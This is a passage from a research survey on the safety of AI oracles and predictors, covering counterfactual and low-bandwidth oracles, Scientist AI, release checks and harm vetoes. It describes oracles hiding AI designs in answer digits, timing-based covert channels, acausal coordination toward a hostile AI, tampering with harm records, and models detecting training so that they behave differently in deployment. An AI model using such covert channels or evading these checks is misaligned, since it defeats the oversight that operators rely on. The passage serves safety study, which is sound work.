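Some designs go beyond hiding the oracle's answer and have it predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein point out that people in that world still want the answer, so they may build another oracle. If that one also predicts a world without itself, the people in its world build a third. The first oracle's answer then depends on a series of imagined oracles and ends up at a self-consistent value, as it did with the user who kept asking.

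The series stops if the oracle predicts a world in which nobody can build oracles, but that world is very different from ours. Hudson and Treutlein think it might still contain useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also hard to say what would have to be missing from such a world, because trading programs and ordinary people make self-fulfilling predictions too. And operators can't train an oracle on such a world, because no real question ever gets resolved there.

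They also suggest replacing the oracle with a much simpler one that gives fixed answers. If the simple oracle always announced a profit of 6, the real one would predict 7.8. This gives a definite answer about a world close to ours, but the answer depends on which simple oracle is chosen, and the real one must not influence that choice. A commenter proposed a world in which oracles exist but nobody can read their predictions, so people there would have no reason to build a second one.

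A language model can have a similar problem even without readers, because it normally writes by continuing its own earlier output. If it infers that it wrote the text so far, any continuation is a correct prediction of what it will write next. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this for commercial reasons, since a model that treats any continuation as correct is of little use.

### Short answers that add up

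Combining answers is also a problem for low-bandwidth oracles, whose safety depends on their designers having checked every answer on a short list. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers. The designers have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. They have checked all 32 messages each oracle can send, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs the two can send together. At a minute each, checking every pair would take 17 hours, and adding a third oracle would raise that to 546 hours.

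The split is safe if the operators verify the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. This doesn't work when the question is which share will perform best next week. If the first oracle names a group of 32 shares, the operators can check its answer in a week, but by then the second half is no use to them. If they run the second oracle before the first one's reward is settled, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both released.

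A single oracle can do the same over several questions if its reward covers all of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to depend only on the next answer. Similarly, *Contest* ran each oracle once per episode and required entrants who wanted several oracles on the same problem to explain why that would be safe.

Armstrong later noted that oracles run in sequence can coordinate on a message without a secret agreement. If the second oracle can see the first answer, the first only has to give its half of the message, and the second then does best by completing it. If both answer at the same time, without seeing each other's answers, oracles that consider only the effects of their own answers cannot coordinate this way.

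### Messages from a later system

cousin_it, the contestant who suggested predicting a message from your future self, also pointed out how a series of such predictions could go wrong. Suppose an oracle answers on Tuesday a question about Thursday, and suppose that if an erasure hides its answer, a hostile AI will take control of the world on Wednesday. That AI can set the outcome on Thursday to match whatever the oracle said. If it does so only for answers containing instructions that would lead people to build it sooner, the oracle scores best by including those instructions. Usually there is no erasure, so people read them on Tuesday.

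Another oracle might answer a question on Monday about Wednesday. If an erasure hides Monday's answer, people will probably still read Tuesday's and build the hostile AI that day. Monday's oracle then has the same reason to include the instructions, and so does one that answers on Sunday. As long as the forecasts overlap in time, the hostile AI can arrive earlier and earlier.

Dai noticed that this depends on how the hostile AI makes decisions. The AI that rewards the oracle exists only in the world where nobody read the answer, so it gives something up there for a benefit in a world that didn't happen. Philosophers call a similar puzzle counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a coin, and when it lands tails asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, the stranger would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. An AI that refuses to pay the $100 wouldn't reward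 the oracle. The oracle only has to predict what the AI would do, so it needs no unusual reasoning itself.

The precaution that came out of the discussion under *Contest* is for everyone to stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hides a forecast that looks N days ahead. If an erasure happens on Monday and nobody consults an oracle on Tuesday, there is no Tuesday answer that could make the hostile AI arrive sooner, so Monday's oracle gains nothing from the instructions. Operators could insure their customers against the interruption, since erasures are rare.

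The pause barely reduces an oracle's availability for short forecasts but greatly reduces it for long ones. With one question a day and a one in a hundred chance of an erasure each time, an oracle that looks two days ahead would be available 98% of the time. One that looks a year ahead would run for about 100 days and then stop for a year, making it available about a fifth of the time. Every other operator has to pause too, since a single rival who kept publishing could keep the series going. The pause also doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises during it without any oracle's help.

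Armstrong suggested other ways to interrupt the series, such as forecasting only a few minutes ahead or agreeing on a date beyond which no forecast may extend. He also proposed shutting the oracle down without reward if a takeover seemed imminent, so that a hostile AI would have to defeat the shutdown system before it could give out any reward.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If one of the listed options would stop a hostile AI that is about to arise, an oracle that expects the AI to reward it will recommend a different option. A pure predictor with no reward is vulnerable too. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a future AI could publish a paper designed to manipulate people today, expecting a present-day model to predict the paper and show it to them. Even an imperfect prediction of that paper could be dangerous.

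### Oracles that reason alike

In Armstrong's first analysis, a series of forecasts could only hasten a hostile AI that was coming anyway. He later added that oracles could create one by cooperating. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes two counterfactual oracles that each use the last digits of their answer to hide the design of an AI that would reward the other. When an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people will probably read the second one's. If they build the AI it describes, the first oracle gets the highest possible reward.

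An oracle's own message never helps it, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads that message. Two oracles that consider only the effects of their own answers therefore have no reason to include one. But if they know that they reason in the same way, each may conclude that the other will include a message exactly if it does, and then both gain by including one. Hiding the design in the last digits barely reduces their accuracy. Tests during training might not detect this kind of reasoning because, as Hudson and Treutlein point out, it changes nothing until the oracles can gain by cooperating.

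An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answers can still be drawn into cooperating with someone else's oracle that reasons differently. If the other oracle has already committed to the message, and the resulting AI will reward only oracles that reciprocated, the first oracle's best answer is to join in. Armstrong's remedy is an oracle that first works out what everyone would do if it, and every system that reasons like it, gave a fixed default answer. It then chooses its best answer to that situation, so the other oracle gains nothing by offering a deal. But the oracle has to assume that it is the one in this particular box. A commenter objected that training can't guarantee this, because a distant AI could be simulating the same box with the same instructions.

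Another commenter found a version that needs no cooperation. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. Suppose both predictions contain the code of the same hostile AI. In the world without the crop oracle, people build the AI from the share prices, and the AI then manipulates the harvests so that the yields contain its code. This makes the crop prediction correct, and the share prediction is correct for the same reason. Such a pair of predictions may exist, but the oracles wouldn't necessarily find it. If they start from ordinary forecasts and correct them step by step, they have no particular reason to arrive at numbers that contain a computer program.

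Nobody has shown any of this in a trained system, and the hostile AI would have to take over before the forecast comes due. Bengio and colleagues argue that the coordination is an obstacle, because the harms they consider require a predictor to make many errors that fit together, and their training doesn't reward it for doing so. But their guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact.

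## Short lists of permitted answers and what they cost

To cooperate, oracles usually need answers long enough to carry a plan or the design of another AI. A low-bandwidth oracle can't send such an answer because it can only pick from its designers' list, L. At the end of the episode, it receives a reward for that single answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which share will do best over the next week. The oracle names a share, people read the answer and trade on it if they like, and after a week the operators rank the shares by performance. If the list has |L| shares and the named one finishes in place r(o), where 1 is the best, the reward is

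R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

With five shares, naming the winner scores 1, and the lower places score 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. This scoring favours shares with a good average finish, which may not be what an investor wants. Suppose share A has a 40% chance of finishing first and otherwise finishes last, while share B always finishes second. Naming A scores 0.4 on average and naming B scores 0.75, although B never wins. An operator who cares only about the winner could give 1 for first place and 0 for any other.

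Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what the operators want without seeing the formula. People could then ask for things they can recognise but not define, though the oracle's target would be how they later judge its answer.

### When naming an answer changes which answer is best

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore look for questions where reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They add a blank answer to the list, meaning the oracle says nothing, and call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would earn the most reward after a blank also earns the most when the oracle gives an answer.

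Suppose three shares would gain 5%, 4% and 1% in a week if the oracle named none of them, and being named adds half a percentage point to a share's gain. Naming the 4% share raises its gain only to 4.5%, so the 5% share gains the most whichever one the oracle names, and the oracle does best by naming it. If being named adds 3 points instead, the 4% share gains 7% when named and beats the 5% share. The oracle can then earn the full reward by naming either of the top two shares, so its choice decides which one gains the most.

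The condition protects only the choice of the best answer. In the half-point case, the top share still gains 5.5% instead of 5%. Operators can't check the condition exactly, because that requires knowing the gains in advance. They can only judge whether readers are likely to move the outcome by more than the gap between the leading candidates.

The worst questions are those where naming an outcome is enough to bring it about. If a regulator asks an oracle which of ten banks will fail first and publishes the answer, a run on whichever bank it names could make the answer true. The oracle would then be choosing which bank fails, even though it can give only ten answers.

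### Funding one recommended project and one random one

For some questions, nobody can rank the whole list afterwards. A funder who pays only for the research project that the oracle recommends has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project drawn at random from the same list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judgement can be entirely subjective. For Armstrong's million AI safety projects, the low-bandwidth version in *Contest* rewards the oracle if the judges think after a year that the recommended team did better than the random one.

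If the judges are consistent, this win-or-lose reward equals the ranking reward on average. The rival is equally likely to be any other project on the list, and the recommended project beats the ones ranked below it, so it wins with probability (|L| − r(o))/(|L| − 1). Even with a million projects on the list, the funder only has to pay for two to get an unbiased estimate of the recommended project's place in the ranking.

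The estimate is poor at the top of the ranking. The best project always beats a randomly chosen rival, and the 100th-best does so 99.99% of the time. Training would need thousands of year-long comparisons to detect the difference. The method is better at avoiding weak projects than at finding the best one. Rewarding the margin of victory would help if the best project is far ahead of the others.

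If being chosen by an oracle helps a team, that effect counts towards the score here, unlike with a counterfactual oracle. But judges who know which project the oracle recommended may favour it. The funder could reduce this bias by not telling the judges.

### What an answer is worth

A shorter list gives the oracle fewer ways to influence the user and also makes its answers less useful. Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024), in *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, define the value of information as the expected payoff it adds:

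V(I) = U(I) − U(0)

Here U(I) is the best payoff a decision-maker can expect with an amount I of information, and U(0) is the best they can expect without any. One way to measure I, which suits a short list of answers, is to count the possible messages. Each extra bit doubles that count.

Suppose that one of four options pays 10, the others pay nothing, and the user has no idea which is which.

| Length of the answer | Outcomes the oracle can choose among | Expected payoff | Value of the answer |
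|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One bit | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two bits | 4 | 10 | 7.5 |

With one bit, the oracle can tell the user which pair of options contains the winner, and the user guesses between the two. No other code would do better, because the user takes one option for each possible answer. Two answers can therefore lead to at most two of the four options, and the winner is among them half the time. Each additional outcome that the oracle can bring about is worth exactly 2.5 to the user.

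If the user would take the same option whatever the oracle answered, the expected payoff would stay at 2.5. An answer is therefore valuable to the user only if it could change their decision. A list needs no more answers than the user has options. Here the user has only four, so a third bit would add nothing for them, but it would give the oracle spare messages that it could use to signal to another oracle.

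Short answers sacrifice less usefulness when the question is about a single number. Belavkin and colleagues show that if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, each bit can at best halve the typical error. A fund manager whose own estimate of a company's profit is typically off by 4 could at best reduce that to 2 with one bit, and to 0.125 with five. Learning only whether the profit will be above or below the estimate reduces the error to about 2.4. By contrast, someone who wants the oracle to write a plan loses nearly all the benefit when the answer has to fit in five bits.

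### Ten bits from a stronger model

How useful a few bits are also depends on the questions people ask. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* with two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Opus's answers total ten bits, compared with about 18,000 bits for one of its ordinary answers to a competition maths problem.

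This setup amounts to a low-bandwidth oracle with an unusual list, because the weaker model writes all the final answers on it. Ten yes-or-no answers can combine in 1,024 ways, so Opus can choose among at most 1,024 final answers for a given problem.

Among problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, Haiku solved 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones after receiving ten answers from Opus. But most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19% of the school maths problems it had failed, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which an oracle facing a real question could not.

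On AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, Haiku recovered about 7% with Opus's help. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any such number, so Haiku could have had every answer by asking for its digits in binary. In the transcripts, Haiku mostly asked whether its own steps were right, and sometimes checked every step of an approach that was wrong from the start. Raising the limit from 10 questions to 100 produced only small, inconsistent gains. On programming problems, letting Opus write the questions as well raised the recovery rate from 38% to 52%, which suggests that a short channel limits users partly because they don't know what to ask.

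### What counting bits leaves out

If a government asks an oracle whether a missile attack has begun, the one-bit answer "yes" could start a war. Capping the length of an answer limits how many outcomes the oracle can choose among, but not how bad any of them can be.

In the example with four options, suppose the user doesn't know whether a two-bit oracle is honest or hostile, and a hostile one always names a losing option. Following its advice beats guessing if the chance that it is honest is above 25%. Adding a fifth option that loses 1,000, which the user would take only on the oracle's advice, raises that threshold to 99.3%, because a hostile oracle would name that option.

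Somebody therefore has to judge whether each answer is safe given its question, because a "yes" that is harmless for one question can be disastrous for another. At a minute each, reviewing a million research projects would take almost two years without a break. The reviewer would also have to spot any project that sounds sensible but would help build a dangerous AI.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permitting everything shorter. This allows general answers without someone having to read each one, but nobody knows K, which also depends on who receives the message. Rinberg and colleagues point out that two parties who share a language model can communicate a complex idea in very few bits, because the message only has to specify how the idea differs from what the model would have written anyway. A model could therefore expand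 a string of bits that means nothing to a person into a detailed plan.

A commenter on *Contest* asked how hackers widen channels that are supposed to be narrow. One way is to encode information in the timing of a reply. An oracle that can reply at any second within an hour has 3,600 moments to choose from, so its timing can convey nearly 12 bits, compared with one bit for the "yes" or "no" itself. Operators can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

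### Advising and acting

Short lists are the strictest version of the idea that AI systems should advise and leave people to act. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this broader idea in a 2012 critique, part of which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool summarises the result for a person while the agent carries out the action. He thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone because it has no goal beyond displaying its results.

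Karnofsky distinguished his tools from oracles, which he described as agents trapped in a box. Yudkowsky disagreed that they were so different, and in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) he treated Karnofsky's tools as oracles that make plans and don't modify themselves. *Tools want to become agents* raises a separate problem. When a person asks such a system for the best plan, the plan will often involve using the system itself as an agent, since it may be the most capable resource the person has. Designers who restrict an oracle to a list of plans can leave that plan off the list.

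Gwern, an independent writer, made the economic case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. When people speed up one step of a process, the slowest remaining step limits the gain. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People also tend to lose the ability to check a system that has become much better than they are. Gwern says that from around 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games in chess tournaments where players could consult computers. Customers also mostly want results rather than advice, such as being at their destination rather than knowing the best route to it.

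Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and when to stop. It can always refrain from acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. But this argument compares only how well the two perform, not how much damage each could do. Language models also gained much of their broad ability by predicting existing text, which requires no actions in the world, although reinforcement learning has since added a good deal.

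The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are deliberately making their systems act more like agents because users want it and it makes business sense. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he helped found, that he had once suspected so few experts worried about AI because of the tool-agent distinction, but no longer thought they had such a reason.

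In 2012, Karnofsky accepted that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals, but argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe agents. His remedy was security that stopped people from launching such agents. He has since joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that many developers aren't racing reluctantly, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them.

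A trading firm can't have a person approve every order, but a foundation that chooses research projects once a year loses only 2% of the year if a committee spends a week examining the oracle's recommendation. Short lists are therefore most practical for large, infrequent decisions, but those are often the decisions where a single wrong answer does the most damage. Approval can also become a formality, as in one commenter's sketch, in response to Karnofsky's critique, of a tool that prints its recommended action and invites the user to press Enter to achieve world peace.

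### Caps on outgoing data

Companies have adopted one limit on output because it protects their own property. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Because the weight files are very large, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested protecting them by capping the total data that can leave the servers. Even an attacker in full control of a server couldn't exceed the cap.

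In May 2025, Anthropic confirmed that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate at which data leaves the systems holding its weights. The company expects the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. Its full report describes the measure as experimental and as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes further and calls for caps built into the hardware, which would hold even if every other defence failed. It suggests that companies stay under the cap by removing a model's reasoning from its responses and sending out only the necessary information.

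A company can't cap its outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about the work of Rinberg and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about a terabyte. An attacker who used the whole allowance could therefore steal the model in a day. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower cap, and the theft would then take between 5 and 10 days. If ten yes-or-no answers could reliably replace a full response, it would take about 250 days, but the method isn't reliable enough for that. An attacker who used the full allowance would also cut off every customer, as one commenter pointed out, so the company would probably notice well before the theft was complete.

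The cap is a form of boxing that works because the weights are so large, but it does little to limit persuasive messages, which are small. An AI outperformed champion debaters with 294-word replies of less than 2 kilobytes each, and a terabyte a day allows more than 500 million of them.

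## Training a predictor that gains nothing from its effects

Caps and short lists limit what a finished system can send. Another approach is to train the system so that it never picks an answer for its effects. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing such a system, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's results at the World Cup. The player could be right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. An oracle could similarly help make its own predictions come true whenever people act on its answers.

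In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing what to say, and consequence-aware if it doesn't. An oracle that predicts a counterfactual world can still be consequence-aware, because it may know that people in the real world will read its answer. Hudson and Treutlein compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows that the fight is fictional, but may still pick the answer that impresses their friends.

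An oracle can also be consequence-blind while predicting the real world. Its model of the world might include a machine that publishes profit forecasts and investors who follow them, without identifying the oracle as that machine. A capable oracle might simulate that machine, which simulates another, and so reach a self-consistent forecast, like the oracles that made predictions about a hypothetical world without themselves. If a question has several self-consistent answers, nobody knows which one this process would reach. Hudson and Treutlein still think it could be safer than an oracle that chooses among them for a purpose, and point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

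They conclude that predicting a hypothetical world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

### What old data cannot settle

Suppose developers train an oracle on old questions with known outcomes, which its answers did not affect. One network might learn to predict what profits would be without a forecast, and another might learn to make its forecasts match the recorded profits. Both give the same answers in training, so they get the same score. Their answers differ only once people read the forecasts, when the first would answer 6 and the second 10.5.

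Training on hidden answers to live questions narrows the possibilities, but the oracle can still know that people will read most of what it writes. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it exists, because it wouldn't know it can influence the world and so would have no reason to try. To build one, developers would have to find and delete the system's knowledge of itself, or remove every hint of its existence from the training data. A capable system might still infer that it exists from a fact as general as "machines can make predictions". Hudson and Treutlein think that an oracle blind to all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make one more likely.

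### Recording claims as claims

Scientist AI, designed by Bengio and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt so far. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of available actions, goals and intelligence. A fixed output channel limits only the actions. Scientist AI is also meant not to acquire goals, while its intelligence is left unrestricted.

A predictor can acquire goals from its training text. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and a language model that learns to continue their writing also learns how people pursue such aims. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a program to rewrite the data before training. The program would present direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and record everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth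 Society's FAQ in 2025 included the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², rather than presenting that claim as a fact.

If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the training data instead recorded that somebody made these claims, it would only teach the predictor more about the people who make them. An instruction to "ignore previous instructions" would likewise become a record that somebody wrote those words.

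The trained predictor receives a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that the statement is true. Most statements never appear in the data as facts, so the predictor has to learn about their truth indirectly. Whenever a record reports that someone made a claim, the training method must consider the claim's truth as a possible explanation. One fact can explain many records, including measurements and claims in different languages. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour learning facts over imitating people, but they list this as an assumption to test. A widely shared mistake can also explain many records, so the assumption is probably most reliable where there are many measurements.

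Training aims at a target called the Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world and favours simpler ones. Models that explain the data well become more probable, and the rest become less so. The answer to a question is then the average of all the models' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. In symbols, for a prior P₀ and a fixed dataset D, the probability of y given x is

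P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

This formula doesn't depend on what publishing the answer would cause. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call it honest only in the sense that its answers aren't chosen for their effects. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible, so a real predictor can only approximate it.

### No feedback from published answers

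Consequence-invariant training prohibits any signal that rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its published answers cause. This rules out training on users' approval, and also some less obvious practices. Suppose developers test three predictors in the simulated market by publishing a forecast from each in turn, then keep the most accurate. Forecasts of 6, 7.8 and 10.5 miss by 1.8, 1.08 and 0, so the developers would keep the third predictor, which raised the profit most. Their selection rule produces this result without any predictor having to plan it.

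The predictor may still learn about the consequences of forecasts. After a forecast is published, developers can add the outcome to a later dataset and train a new predictor on it. They can also set up small artificial cases in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

The predictor must treat its own published answer as an intervention, meaning a value that somebody sets from outside. An intervention changes only what happens afterwards. If the predictor instead treated a published forecast of 10.5 as evidence, it might infer that the company was already doing well, since otherwise the predictor wouldn't have made that forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the predictor during training how likely an event would be if it gave a certain answer, even one it wouldn't actually give, and repeat this for many answers. In the company example, it would learn that publishing 6 leads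 to 7.8 and publishing 10.5 leads to 10.5, without having to choose between them. How to ensure accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, by relabelling future events that are equally likely under the prior, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Consequence-invariant training treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A reward for bringing about heads fails this test, because swapping the labels turns it into a reward for tails.

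One of their examples shows what the definition prevents. A marker moves one step left or right along a line of numbers, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could be perfectly accurate and still steer the marker toward 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because its pull at −3 must be the opposite of its pull at 3, and steering toward 5 requires a pull to the right from both places.

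Such a predictor could still pull the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The amount of protection the property gives therefore depends on how many symmetries a situation has, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse this. They also concede that the property is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

The predictor always answers. The separate program that chooses among self-consistent answers, by a rule such as Heitzig's, also decides whether to publish one. Unlike the training process, this program may take consequences into account, using criteria that people can audit. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the number is released and if nothing is released. If releasing the number raises the estimated probability by at least a set threshold, the user gets no prediction.

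LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds it.

The program compares risks by their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 30% adds about 3.7 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 30% to 31% adds only 0.05, even though a percentage point matters a lot if the harm is a catastrophe. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong if a doctor urgently needs one.

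### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

A predictor that falls short of the posterior might underestimate harm in exactly the cases where the program relies on it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the release check, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

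chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on sorting predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. To use invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

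In each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so the same limit applies to it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the reasons for believing that C_bad and R_shell are small, because nobody can compute either of them directly.

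The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the predictor would have to approve all 10,000. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all of them would be 10^−20,000.

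Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw can cause many mistakes. If 1% of the predictors in a band failed to recognise that flattery can harm people, they might approve all 10,000 replies, which would make the share 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect broad errors to move a predictor into a different band, but R_shell is the largest share in any band, so a band with many such predictors would still make the bound useless.

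The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training. If no training signal favours harmful predictors, training can favour them only by accident, because harmfulness is correlated with something it does select for, such as accuracy. Hubinger suggests that a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler to find, and this would create such a correlation. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to appear in the predictor's written explanations or cause a sustained pattern of errors that the loss penalises. They admit that beliefs the system can't put into words might stay hidden.

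Researchers could test the claim that R_shell is small by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

If training reached the posterior exactly, C_bad would no longer matter. The posterior would still have to be safe over a long run of answers with the release check in place, and Bengio and colleagues assume that it would be. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many small permitted risks can add up.

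### Outside the theorem

The theorem covers hidden goals in one predictor, but not misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation is now working on the agents.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an agent, which is a familiar objection to tools. The release check could stop that answer, but only if the predictor predicted the harm. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their predictor, like the tools Gwern discussed, can't choose what data to collect. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages them instead of seeking an experiment that would decide between them. Bengio and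 colleagues also rule out starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the predictor from scratch.

Neither group reports having trained such a predictor. The closest experiment concerns whether a model can tell that it is being trained. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), also at LawZero, disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters as they processed one sentence of a text. The researchers either blanked out part of the activity, as a training technique called dropout does, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. All the models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart.

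A predictor with this ability could in principle be accurate during training but behave differently in use, so a low training loss would be weaker evidence of safety. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses the signal in this way.

### Vetoing another system's actions

LawZero also wants to use the predictor to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on one component. How cautious the veto should be is the subject of earlier work by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. The difficulty is that nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Suppose three theories remain possible and disagree about whether an action is harmful. (The numbers are invented.)

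| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 9% | 60% | 5.4% |
| C | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

Averaging the theories gives a 7.3% chance of harm, which is far too low if B is true. The 2024 paper proposes using the theory with the largest product, here B, and vetoing the action if B's 60% estimate is above the permitted limit. The researchers prove that an estimate chosen this way is eventually at least as high as the true risk, if the observations are independent draws from the same source and the prior gives the true theory some probability. They don't calculate how much data this takes.

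Observations usually aren't independent when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the researchers rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, and use the highest risk estimate among these. With α at 5%, they keep A and B, and the estimate is 60%. With α at 20%, they keep only A, and the estimate is 1%. With α at 0.5%, they keep all three, and the estimate is 100%.

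If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk. For 95% confidence and a prior probability of 1%, α has to be below 0.05%. A strong guarantee therefore requires taking very improbable theories into account, and a single one that predicts harm can cause a harmless action to be rejected.

This was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent's goal is high payouts, which conflicts with safety. It starts out treating 1,024 theories of the payouts as equally likely. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each, a veto with very low α prevented most explosions but blocked almost everything, so the agent earned little. With α near 1, the veto rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the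 theories.

For comparison, the researchers tested a veto that knew the true payout rule. It still allowed many explosions when it permitted any action with a risk of up to 10%. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would cause an explosion in 93% of games. A release check that judges answers one at a time also lets small risks add up.

The agent could also tamper with the record of harm, so that an explosion is recorded as safe. Until the record first fails, a theory about real harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well. A small enough α keeps both theories, so the veto can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. The researchers leave open how to stop an agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. Even a predictor with no goals could be vulnerable to this, because the agent only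 needs to find the predictor's mistakes.

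## Ending the reward before outside effects can pay off

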